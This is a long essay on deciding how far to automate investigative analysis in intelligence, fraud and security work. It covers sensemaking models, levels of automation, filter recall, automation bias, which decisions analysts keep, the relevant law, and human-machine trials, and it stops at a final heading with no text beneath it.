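# How much to automate in investigative analysis: filtering, relevance suggestions and the analyst's judgement

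## What investigators decide and what a machine can do for them

Investigative analysis turns a mass of incomplete and sometimes deceptive material into a supported account of what happened, who did it or what is coming. It is done by intelligence officers, detectives, fraud examiners, computer security teams and lawyers reviewing documents for a lawsuit. They all receive more material than anyone can read, and nobody can say beforehand which parts will matter. Machines have helped with this for decades, mostly by searching and sorting. Language models now also gather sources and draft findings, so the people who run investigations have to decide how much of the work to hand over.

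*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reports interviews with ten US military analysts about assignments they remembered. One analyst had six weeks to judge whether President Estrada of the Philippines would lose office and whether there would be a coup. He had no background in the subject and began with travel books. He then built files on about 125 people and repeatedly sorted them by family, by military unit, by involvement in earlier coup attempts, and by whether they were for or against Estrada, to see how each arrangement fitted his five hypotheses.

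A security team has to decide much faster. A monitoring system raises an alert because an employee's account has logged in from two countries within an hour. The password may have been stolen, or the employee's connection may run through a server abroad. The analyst has a few minutes to close the alert, escalate it or investigate further, and several hundred more are waiting, most of them harmless.

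In a hypothetical fraud inquiry, a manufacturer suspects a purchasing manager of paying a supplier for work that nobody did. The investigators have copied 1,000,000 emails, chat messages, invoices, contracts and bank records. Of these documents, 10,000 are relevant, meaning that an investigator who already knew the whole story would want them in the file. The investigators don't know that number at the start, because they don't yet know the story. At a minute per document, one person would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten working years, to read everything, and 99% of the documents would be irrelevant.

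Investigators make many small decisions about information, even when someone else decides how to act on it. Pirolli and his co-workers concluded from the interviews that making decisions is not a typical part of the analyst's task, since the analyst sifts and writes, and a commander or policymaker acts on the report. That fairly describes who decides what action to take, but the same interviews are full of judgements about which information is plausible, which source to trust and how much weight to give each piece. In the fraud inquiry, the investigators decide whose mailboxes to search, whether an odd invoice deserves a phone call, and when they have read enough. A machine can take over many of these small decisions, often without anyone having called them decisions.

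### The sensemaking loop

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, two researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center, published in 2005 the description of this work that designers of analysts' tools still use most. They treated intelligence analysis as a case of sensemaking: finding information, organising and understanding it, and producing something from it, such as a briefing. Their model has two connected loops. In the foraging loop the analyst looks for material, filters it, reads it and extracts what is useful. In the sensemaking loop the analyst builds up a mental model that fits the evidence. In the fraud inquiry the path forward looks like this:

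1. **Search.** The investigators query the million documents for the supplier's name.
2. **Gather.** They put the promising results into a working folder, which Pirolli and Card called a shoebox.
3. **Extract.** They read the folder and copy out the pieces that bear on the case, such as a payment that went through without a purchase order. These make up the evidence file.
4. **Organise.** They arrange the pieces so that patterns show, perhaps as a timeline or a chart of who approved what. The term for such an arrangement is a schema.
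5. **Hypothesise.** They build a case: the manager invented the work and shared the money with the supplier's owner.
6. **Present.** They write it up for the company's board or a prosecutor.

In *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, a set of slides on the 2005 paper, Rojo describes the foraging loop as a trade-off among exploring (bringing in more documents), enriching (narrowing them to a more precise set) and exploiting (reading them). All three compete for the analyst's time, so a tool that speeds up one changes the balance among them. Fast search lets analysts bring in documents with almost no effort but doesn't speed up reading, which is roughly how they came to have more documents than they can read.

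Investigators rarely follow the list from top to bottom. Pirolli describes a process with many back loops, in which analysts reason from data to theory or from theory to data as opportunities arise. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Data Analysis* likewise lists searching for support and re-evaluating the output among the steps of the second loop.

Suppose a board member reads the draft on the fraud and asks whether the manager could have approved such large payments alone. The investigators re-evaluate their case and find that payments above a certain size need a director's signature. They form a new hypothesis that a director took part. They look for support in the evidence file and find the director's approvals, then return to the million documents and search for the director's name, a spouse's name and the supplier's registered address. An email about a house sale, which everyone had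 skipped, now shows that the director and the supplier's owner once bought a property together.

A document's relevance depends on the hypothesis being investigated, so the new hypothesis changed the relevance of that email. Rojo lists the effort of such follow-up searches among the areas where better tools could help most.

Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) describe a real case in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*. Before 1997, an analyst would have considered reports about Laurent Kabila, an opposition figure in Zaire, to be minor. When Kabila emerged as the leader of the rebel forces in the civil war, old reports of his ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda became a key to explaining his rise. The researchers conclude that any system which reduces or filters data is brittle, because some of the data it removes will be relevant in another context. They argue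 this from examples and do not measure how often it happens. Still, a filter probably cannot avoid the problem entirely, because whoever sets it has only the hypotheses available at the time. In the fraud inquiry, too, a team that suspects only the manager would fail to recognise some of the 10,000 relevant documents even while reading them.

### Four stages and ten levels of automation

The loop describes the work, and a second set of ideas describes what a machine can take on. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages, each of which has a counterpart in an investigation:

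- **Acquiring information.** The system copies the mailboxes, turns scanned invoices into text and selects which documents enter the review queue.
- **Analysing information.** It groups messages by topic, links one bank account to two company names, or estimates the chance that an invoice is false.
- **Choosing an action.** It proposes that the team interview the director next, or picks which alert to pass up.
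- **Carrying out the action.** It freezes a payment, sends a request to the bank or disables an employee's account.

The third stage is a slightly loose fit for investigation. The model's main audience was concerned with pilots and plant operators, whose actions move aircraft and valves, whereas an analyst's action is mostly the next step of the inquiry.

How much authority the machine has is a separate matter. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with remotely operated underwater vehicles, and devised a ten-level scale for it that spread to many other fields. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues made standard, the levels are, in paraphrase:

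1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers the full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for that.
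10. It acts on its own and ignores the person.

For the login alert, a system at level 3 shows the analyst three likely explanations. At level 4 it suggests only one, a stolen password. At level 5 it locks the account if the analyst agrees, and at level 6 it locks the account in ten minutes unless the analyst objects. At level 8 it closes the alert as harmless and keeps a record that the analyst can look up. The differences between levels also depend on workload, because an analyst with three hundred alerts waiting may not have time to object within ten minutes.

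Parasuraman and colleagues allow a system to have a different level of automation at each stage. Its overall automation therefore rises when the machine moves into later stages or gains authority within a stage, and researchers have since tested how people's performance changes as this happens. Both stage and level matter when assessing an actual tool. A document filter in the fraud inquiry belongs to the first stage, acquiring information, but it may operate at about level 8, holding back 950,000 documents automatically, with investigators finding out which ones only if they ask. A manager who describes such a system as merely collecting the material understates what it does.

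A machine can now take part in every step of the loop. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) describes an analyst's activities as people traditionally do them and as a joint system of people and machines might do them. In the joint version, the machine learns from the analyst's searches and suggests new items without being asked. It alerts two analysts when their inquiries overlap, develops hypotheses with the analyst, and searches the data for evidence for and against them. Once the analyst has picked a working hypothesis, the machine drafts the report. The survey described this as a possibility, and language models have since made much of it routine.

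Language models have also blurred the stages of analysis. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its analysis with earlier work by untrained people recruited online. When they let the model approach the task in its own way, it covered 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key, while the people covered 4. But it covered only 6 of the key facts, none in full detail, while the people covered 17 completely. When the researchers prescribed the steps one by one, the model covered 9 facts but only 3 hypotheses.

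GPT-4 is several generations old and the test used only ten documents, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The more lasting observation is that the model merged the steps of the loop, forming hypotheses while it was still extracting facts. An investigator who receives the result may have no separate evidence file to check. Li and colleagues also show how detail can go missing. One extracted fact was that a person had "financial ties" to another, where the answer key recorded cheques drawn on a numbered account at a named bank. A fraud investigator could use the extracted fact only as a lead, because it omits the payment details that would serve as evidence.

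### What the analyst can still see and do

The ten levels are fine-grained, and people who buy or build tools tend to speak of filters, rankings and recommendations instead. They use these words loosely, but in practice the three differ in how much they leave open to the analyst.

| Form | What the machine does | What the analyst still sees | What the analyst can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Holds back items that fail a test | The items that passed | Search the discard pile, if the system keeps it open |
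| Ranking | Puts all the items in order | Everything in principle, the top of the list in practice | Re-sort, or start somewhere else |
| Suggestion | Flags or labels an item as probably important | The item, its flag and the unflagged items around it | Ignore the flag and read on |
| Recommendation | Proposes a conclusion or a next step | The proposal, with whatever reasons come attached | Accept it, reject it or ask for another |
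| Automatic decision | Closes, escalates or acts | The outcome, and perhaps a log | Reverse it later, on noticing it |

The discard pile is the set of items a filter has held back. Rankings and flags are both relevance suggestions. They mark an item as probably relevant, and the analyst can still inspect it and its neighbours.

Patterson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that filters, summarisers and tools that choose the search terms make the user rely heavily on the machine being right, while sorting, highlighting and clustering make the user rely on it only slightly. Summarisers belong with filters because a summary filters the contents of a document, and its reader does not see the sentences it leaves out.

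When a search returns more documents than an analyst can read, ranking them has much the same effect as filtering them. One analyst told Patterson and colleagues about being given 24 hours to report everything known about command and control structures in Somalia, a country that no analyst had been tracking. A keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and the analyst expected to scan perhaps 15,000 in a day. However the results were ordered, that order would determine which 27,000 or so went unread.

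The reader of a ranked list can still change the order. Patterson and colleagues observed that users often preferred to browse by date or source rather than by the computed relevance score, because they knew what a date meant but could not tell how the score was calculated.

### Recall, precision and automation bias

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the filter lets through. Precision is the share of the items let through that are relevant. Suppose the filter in the fraud inquiry passes 50,000 documents, of which 8,000 are relevant:

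- Recall = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%
- Precision = 8,000 / 50,000 = 16%

The investigators now have a twentieth as much to read, and about one document in six is relevant instead of one in a hundred. The filter has also discarded 2,000 relevant documents. A looser filter would recover some of these (higher recall), but a larger share of the documents it kept would usually be irrelevant (lower precision).

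A third number, the elusion rate, is the share of the discard pile that is relevant, here 2,000 / 950,000, or about 0.2%. This rate looks excellent even though the filter discarded one in five relevant documents. Accuracy is even more misleading when relevant documents are rare. A filter that discarded all one million documents would be 99% accurate.

The investigators can calculate precision from the documents they read, but they have to estimate recall by sampling the discard pile, because they don't know the total number of relevant documents (here, 10,000). Recall also counts every relevant document equally, so even a good estimate doesn't show whether the missing 2,000 are further copies of invoices already in the file or include the one email about the house.

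Automation bias is the human error of following a machine's output, or failing to look further because the machine has flagged nothing, when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. For example, an investigator might accept the label "routine payment" although a bank record already in the file contradicts it, or pass over a strange contract because the machine didn't flag it. Experimenters have observed both kinds of error.

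A person who relies on a machine that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily biased, since relying on it may have been the best choice given the available evidence. An investigator could catch a mistaken flag by reading the flagged document, but a mistaken filter hides the document that could reveal the error, so even an unbiased investigator will go wrong.

### Too little automation and too much

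One response would be to limit the machine to simple search and leave all judgement to people. Patterson and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave ten professional intelligence analysts about 2,000 reports and asked for the causes and consequences of the Ariane 501 rocket's failure on its maiden flight in 1996. The topic was outside the analysts' immediate expertise. They could search by keyword, browse titles and dates, and copy passages into a text editor.

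The analysts narrowed their searches quickly by adding keywords, then worked from what was left. All ten missed some of the nine documents that the researchers had rated as most valuable. Four analysts who found some of the nine and relied on them took longer, read more and made fewer inaccurate statements than four who did not. The study had too few people and only one scenario, so it cannot show whether the extra reading produced the better briefings. It does show fairly clearly that people with little automation still filter, using a handful of search terms chosen early, when they know least. The fraud team would do the same, reading whatever mentions the supplier and the manager and leaving most of the million documents unread.

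Heavy automation can go wrong in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the fraud team marks its first few hundred documents as relevant or not, and a system learns from those marks which of the rest to let through. At that point the team suspects only the manager, so the marks reflect that suspicion. The system gives the email about the house a low score and holds it back. In effect, this rules out anyone above the manager before the team has thought to ask whether they took part. The final report could cite genuine documents for every statement and still name one culprit where there were two. Somebody set the threshold in the first week, probably as a technical matter, and it limited the inquiry without any investigator ever giving way to a machine.

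## Listing the decisions and marking those the analyst keeps

Whoever set the fraud team's filter probably did not realise they were making a decision about suspects. A team can guard against this by listing every decision in its investigations before it buys or configures a tool, then marking which decisions a person keeps, which a machine may make and which they share. To make the list, someone has to acknowledge that setting a threshold is a decision and write a name beside it.

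### Writing the list

The easiest way to find the decisions is to go back through a closed case and note each point at which somebody could have chosen differently. Date ranges, search terms and score thresholds all count. An entry such as "review the documents" is too coarse, because it covers leaving documents out, judging the rest and deciding whom to believe, and a machine may be good at one of these and bad at another. For the fraud inquiry the list might run:

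1. **Framing the question.** The board asks whether the purchasing manager took money, or whether anybody did.
2. **Authorising collection.** The company's lawyer decides whose mailboxes the team may copy, and for which years.
3. **Excluding material.** The team decides which of the million documents nobody will normally read.
4. **Judging relevance.** A reviewer decides whether an odd invoice belongs in the file.
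5. **Rating a source.** An investigator decides how far to believe a former colleague who disliked the manager.
6. **Linking identities.** Someone decides that the "Chris" in an email is the supplier's owner.
7. **Choosing hypotheses.** The team decides which explanations to pursue and which to drop.
8. **Stating confidence.** The author of the report writes "probably" or "almost certainly".
9. **Acting against a person.** The company suspends the manager, or goes to the police.
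10. **Closing the case.** The lead investigator decides that the team has looked hard enough.

It helps to record who makes each decision now, because it isn't always the analyst. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes a cycle that begins with direction, when a decision-maker sets the priorities, and ends with that decision-maker's feedback. In practice, analysts do a good deal of the directing themselves. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts, and one said that customers often don't realise exactly what they need. That analyst would go back and ask what the customer was trying to do, what they had already read and what they did not need to know. An organisation chart would show the customer as the person who frames the question,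 so a tool built from the chart would treat the customer's first wording as final.

### Five questions to ask of each decision

1. Can someone undo an error?
2. Can someone check the output for less than the cost of doing the work?
3. Who holds the context that the material lacks?
4. Who answers for the result?
5. Does machine reading reduce or increase the intrusion into private lives?

An error is only reversible in practice if somebody notices it in time. If the team freezes a payment by mistake, the supplier will soon ring to complain, but nobody will ring about a document that the filter wrongly held back. Some errors are permanent even when they are noticed at once. For example, investigators who have read the manager's letters to a solicitor will still know what the letters said.

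People in the same job can disagree about whether an action is reversible. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. One analyst thought that locking an account by mistake hardly mattered, since an administrator could unlock it the next day, and that acting late was the greater danger. Another thought automated actions were too risky. A manager worried that an automated system might isolate a critical server or block a legitimate partner. Listing account locking and server isolation as separate decisions would probably remove much of this disagreement.

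An investigator can often check quickly whether the items a machine found are correct, but checking that it missed nothing usually takes much longer. Suppose a machine goes through 40,000 payments and lists 200 as having no purchase order. At three minutes each, an investigator can check the 200 in ten hours. Confirming that the machine missed none means going through the other 39,800, which takes 1,990 hours, nearly as long as doing the whole job by hand. Checking a sample takes less time but gives only an estimate of how many were missed. An explanation from the machine doesn't remove the need to check. Some of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed warned that a language model can reason soundly towards a wrong answer, and that the sources it cites are not always reliable.

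Missing context causes a lot of the errors that practitioners complain about. One security manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fitted the pattern and the model had no information about the company's routine. Analysts new to a network also lack this context. For *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, Maxam and Davis (2024) interviewed 11 threat hunters associated with the US Department of Homeland Security, who search other organisations' networks for intruders that the usual defences have missed. When a team arrives, it spends one to three days just learning what normal traffic looks like on that network.

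The answer to the context question can therefore change. The fraud team can give a machine the company's written approval limits, but cannot easily supply what one accountant remembers about a quarrel between the director and the head of audit, at least until somebody interviews the accountant.

For each decision, the list should name the person who answers for the result. A security chief in the Thurner study said the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor could be held responsible for a model's mistake, and that a customer whose files criminals had encrypted would want accountability, whatever the technology. The named person also needs the time and power to decide otherwise, or they would take the blame without being able to change the decision. Hepenstal and colleagues add that analysts have to be able to explain the evidence behind a claim, so they need a record of the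 assumptions and caveats that went into it.

### Whether machine reading reduces intrusion

It is not settled whether a machine reading people's data intrudes on their privacy less than a person reading it. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, put the question to 14 participants from UK government, law enforcement and legal practice. A government lawyer argued that selection by machine does invade privacy, but that it matters that no person is aware of the material in the early stages. A police lawyer, who was more cautious, said that nobody should let a computer do what they wouldn't let a person do, but that within that limit a computer is perhaps less intrusive. A third view is that collecting, storing and processing the data is itself the intrusion, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine reads it.

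In *Bridges* (2020), a man challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition cameras that had scanned his face along with those of passers-by. The English Court of Appeal treated the effect on the privacy of someone scanned but not matched as negligible, and refused to multiply that effect by the number of people scanned, though it found the police's use of the cameras unlawful on other grounds. Janjeva and colleagues report that critics disagree, arguing that a system which scans everyone puts a population under surveillance and that small intrusions can add up to a disproportionate one.

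The British public seems to agree at least partly with the critics. The Alan Turing Institute's *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, published in April 2025, found that people do not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, and that they care about accuracy and fairness as much as privacy. Computer Weekly's article on the study, *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, points out that AI could let an investigation cover far more people than was possible before.

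I think whoever lists the decisions should look hardest at scale, because the usual comparison leaves it out. Suppose that without a machine the fraud team would have copied five mailboxes and read 60,000 messages. With one, it copies 200 mailboxes and people read 50,000 documents. People read a sixth less, but the team searches the mail of forty times as many employees. A fair assessment counts both changes and compares the whole operation with what the team would have done without the machine.

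### The list for the fraud inquiry

The list below gives the five answers for each decision in the fraud inquiry. "Keep" means a person decides. "Share" means the machine proposes or sorts under a rule that a person controls. "Delegate" means the machine decides and people check a sample.

| Decision | Can someone undo an error? | Cheaper to check than to do? | Who holds the missing context? | Who answers? | Effect of machine reading on privacy | Mark |
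|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Yes, after lost weeks | No | The board and the lead investigator | Board chair | Sets how many people come under scrutiny | Keep |
| Authorising collection | No | No | The company's lawyer | The company's lawyer | Increases intrusion, by making wide searches affordable | Keep |
| Excluding material | Only if someone searches the discard pile | Only by sampling | The team, which knows its hypotheses | Lead investigator | Reduces human reading of private messages | Share |
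| Judging relevance | Yes, while the item stays open | Yes, about a minute each | Mostly the documents, once the team has stated its hypotheses | Reviewer | Reduces human reading | Delegate |
| Rating a source | Partly, since later findings rest on it | Sometimes, against bank records | People who know the witness | Interviewing investigator | Little | Keep |
| Linking identities | Yes, until someone acts on the link | Yes, in a company register | Mostly public and company records | Investigator | Increases it, by joining scattered facts about one person | Share |
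| Choosing hypotheses | Yes, if the team records those it drops | No | Team and company staff | Lead investigator | Each new suspect widens the search | Keep |
| Stating confidence | Hardly, once the board has read it | No | The report's author | The report's author | None | Keep |
| Acting against a person | Often not | No | Lawyers, personnel staff and the accused | A named executive | Exposes private facts to more people | Keep |
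| Closing the case | Only if someone reopens it | No | Lead investigator | Lead investigator | Reduces it, if the team deletes its copies | Keep |

A person keeps any decision whose errors nobody can undo, or whose output nobody can check without redoing the work. The machine may take a decision if people can undo its errors and check its output without redoing the work, and if the material contains the context it needs. The person and the machine share the remaining decisions. They also share any decision that would otherwise be delegated but seriously increases intrusion, such as linking identities. The marks reflect a judgement about where to be careful, and a team with different stakes could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

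The machine can still make suggestions about decisions the analyst keeps. It can propose ten more hypotheses about the fraud, and the team loses little by reading them. Letting it remove a hypothesis is riskier, because the team would then stop looking for evidence that might have supported the hypothesis.

The same list gives different results for the login alert. Locking an ordinary employee's account is, in a sense, an action against a person, but someone can reverse it in minutes and the employee will certainly complain. If the machine closes the alert as harmless when the password was stolen, the intruder stays in and nobody hears about it. On these answers, the machine may lock the account, but a person should control the rule under which it closes alerts. Automated sorting is more dangerous than automated action in this case, contrary to what people tend to assume.

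### What practitioners want to keep

*Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (Knack, Carter and Babuta, 2022), the Turing Institute's study of UK intelligence analysts, concluded that machine learning could help them sort and prioritise large volumes of data. But in the study, as quoted by Janjeva and colleagues, analysts generally regard a missed item as the most serious error and have very little tolerance for it. They accept more false alarms when time is short or the stakes are high, because failing to act could be far worse than acting wrongly.

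These wishes are hard to satisfy together. Such an analyst would presumably reject the fraud team's filter for its 2,000 misses, but people searching by hand miss documents too. Analysts can reasonably ask instead for a say in how the filter treats its misses. According to UKAuthority, a news site for the British public sector, the study recommended that analysts help prototype and test the models, and that explanations suit the expertise of the people receiving them.

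The threat hunters in the Homeland Security interviews mostly wanted more automation. Six of the 11 were dissatisfied with the current level, and the hunters estimated that between none and about a third of their process was automatic. They wanted machines to set up equipment, collect logs and learn what normal traffic looks like. Two had doubts about automating further. A team lead feared that automation would become a crutch, and a hunter in a leadership role said that hunting "should start where automation stops", because a skilled intruder has already got past the automatic defences.

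Seven of the 11 had found intruders on their missions, and none of the finds they described came from an automated alert. This is weaker evidence for human judgement than it may appear, because threat hunters arrive after other automated systems have caught what they can. Maxam and Davis acknowledge that the alerts may repeat checks the organisation's own security team has run. The sample is also small and drawn from one department, and six of the 11 had worked with the former threat hunter on the research team.

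Thurner and colleagues found a similar division among 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for reporting and for summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. A majority also preferred assistance to automation for sorting alerts. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the greatest risk, mainly because it could let a real attack through.

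Some teams had already automated more than these preferences suggest. That same security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had deployed a language model to help handle alerts about one account logging in from two distant places. Another team was testing automatic report-writing when interviewed, and later told the researchers that it was in regular use.

Practitioners were ready to hand over reporting, which they called tedious. People may give up tasks they dislike more willingly than tasks that are safe to give up. But a report contains some of the decisions in the table above, such as how confident to sound and which alternative explanations to mention. In the fraud inquiry, a machine might write "the director approved the false payments", which is a stronger claim than "the director's login approved the payments". A team that delegates the drafting should therefore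 list the wording of its main judgements separately.

None of this shows who performs better. Thurner and colleagues say that they report perceptions and did not test what the models can do. Their interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some opinions concern models that their users have since stopped using. Preferences are still useful to whoever makes the list, because they reveal context that outsiders lack and errors that practitioners have seen. But they cannot replace a test on the team's own cases, with known answers.

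*AI and expertise*, published in the CIA's journal in September 2026, starts from a different point. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as itself a form of delegation. Policymakers rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or watch its missiles themselves.

If that is right, being unable to check something at first hand cannot be a sufficient reason for refusing to delegate it, because by that standard no president could use an intelligence service. This is a good argument against analysts keeping every decision, but a weaker one for giving a machine any particular decision, since policymakers delegate to people who can explain themselves, face questions and lose their jobs. To delegate to a machine on similar terms, an agency would need a person who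 can do those things on the machine's behalf and who understands its work well enough to explain it and answer questions honestly.

In June, the same journal had published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), which warns that analysts may give too much weight to machine assessments because they sound authoritative, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Analysts who pass these on may spread an illusion of understanding among their colleagues. This warning applies most directly to choosing hypotheses and stating confidence, for which the table shows no easy check.

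### What law and professional standards reserve to a person

A team is not free to choose how it marks every decision, and decisions about collection are the clearest example. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, surveillance has to be necessary and proportionate, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office approves warrants for interception, equipment interference and bulk datasets. The judges in *Bridges* described weighing proportionality as a matter of judgement, not mathematics, which leaves little room for a computed score.

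Article 11 of the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) prohibits police forces from making decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can permit such decisions but must provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A company running its own fraud inquiry is covered by Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a similar rule with its own exceptions.

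In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU's SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) made it harder for an organisation to satisfy these rules by having a person sign whatever the machine proposes. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it.

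The judgment concerned credit, and courts would have to decide how far it carries over to investigations, but its reasoning fits them uncomfortably well. If a vendor's software scores each employee for likely fraud and the company suspends everyone above 0.9, the score has probably determined the outcome, even if a person signs the letters. In the list, such a score belongs under acting against a person, not under judging relevance.

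The EU's AI Act (2024) attaches duties to the system as well as to the decision. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which in law enforcement include evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending and profiling people during an investigation. It also lists systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, which might include some tools used in a company's fraud inquiry. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. Indexing, searching and translating files would normally qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a document search tool could lose its exemption if the vendor adds a feature that ranks suspects.

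Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone the date to 2 December 2027. A buyer should confirm the date in the current consolidated text. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so intelligence agencies have to consult national law.

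The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets British organisations make many significant decisions automatically, provided that they inform the person affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The police have parallel rules but can withhold these safeguards to avoid obstructing an investigation, in which case a person must reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Whether somebody's involvement is meaningful is partly a question of fact, which an organisation can test while the system is in use.

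Professional standards cover some decisions that data protection law does not. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which governs analysis across the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also defines terms for probability, such as "likely" for 55 to 80%. The directive does not forbid a machine to draft any of this, but to explain the uncertainty an analyst has to know where it came from. That is a reason for the same analyst to rate the sources and state the level of confidence.

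In England and Wales, the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires detectives to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect. A filter trained on documents that incriminate one person could lead detectives to breach this duty unintentionally. In US civil litigation, Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who hands over documents to sign for them after a reasonable inquiry, and a vendor cannot sign in the lawyer's place.

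### When one decision changes another

There is a serious objection to making lists of this kind at all. The practice goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which listed what people and machines each do better. Designers have divided work by similar lists ever since.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that giving a machine one task changes the person's remaining tasks and creates new ones. They therefore reject the assumption behind the practice, that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work as it was, and say the useful question is how people and machines will work together. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, likewise want designers to start from interdependence, meaning what people and machines need from each other while they work.

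The fraud inquiry supports them. In the table, the machine judges relevance and the analyst decides on hypotheses, but a new suspect puts earlier relevance judgements out of date, as happened with the email about the house sale. Using the machine has also added work that is not among the ten decisions: marking examples for it to learn from, checking samples and deciding when to run it again. Blanchard and Taddeo make the more general point that each stage of the intelligence cycle influences those before and after it. For instance, labelling depends on knowing where the data came from, and later analysis depends on the labels.

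Automating one decision may, over several years, weaken analysts' ability to make another. The defence analysts whom Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed could tell that a report was unusual because they had read so many ordinary ones. If a team automates routine reading but leaves experts to frame the questions, it may find years later that its newer analysts lack the experience to take over. One security analyst in the Thurner study had the same fear, and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. Neither study measured such a loss, but a table that treats each decision separately would not show it.

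The best reply is to keep the list and design the handovers between its rows. In *Teaming up with information agents*, van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021) built a tool to try this out on intelligence work. A user might have to explain a drone near a military site, with hypotheses such as espionage or a false alarm, and can work manually, leave everything to simulated software agents or work alongside them. The researchers saw three drawbacks in full autonomy: the user could not correct the agents' mistakes, control which sensitive sources they opened, or steer them with experience or common sense. Their designs put a separate handover phase between manual and autonomous work, and the person keeps some attention on the machine even when it is doing nearly everything. They had not yet tested which arrangement works best, so the designs are still a reasoned proposal.

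*Coactive Design* offers three requirements for a handover. Each party should be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. For the fraud inquiry, a team could write them down as follows:

- **From hypotheses to relevance.** When the lead investigator adds or drops a suspect, the machine scores all million documents again, and the team sees which ones have moved out of the discard pile.
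- **From links to action.** A proposed link between two names arrives with the records behind it, and the executive who may suspend someone can see whether an investigator has confirmed it.
- **From collection to exclusion.** If the machine finds a reference to a mailbox outside the lawyer's authorisation, it stops and asks, and the lawyer decides.
- **From draft to judgement.** The machine leaves the confidence wording blank, and the author fills it in after opening the evidence.

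Designing handovers addresses much of Dekker and Woods's objection, but a team can only design for the dependencies it has noticed. It will discover others in the first weeks of use, when someone ends up doing a job that nobody listed. The team should add that job to the list, along with the name of the person responsible for it.

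## Testing the analyst, the machine and the two together

A well-designed handover does not settle whether a person should take part in a decision at all. A team can find out by running a trial on cases whose answers it knows. The trial needs three arms: the analyst alone, the machine alone, and the analyst using the machine.

Suppose the fraud team tries this on 1,000 old invoices that auditors have since sorted into genuine and false. Investigators classify 80% of them correctly on their own and 86% when they can see the machine's verdict. The machine alone classifies 90% correctly. Without that third test, the team would see that the machine helped the investigators but not that the investigators lowered its accuracy by four points.

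These investigators achieved augmentation, which means that the human with AI does better than the human alone, but not synergy, which means that the two together do better than either one alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the team cannot use the machine alone and should look for augmentation. If the team is free to delegate, it also needs to know whether there is synergy, because without it the team could get more right answers by using only the human or only the machine.

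### What the experiments found

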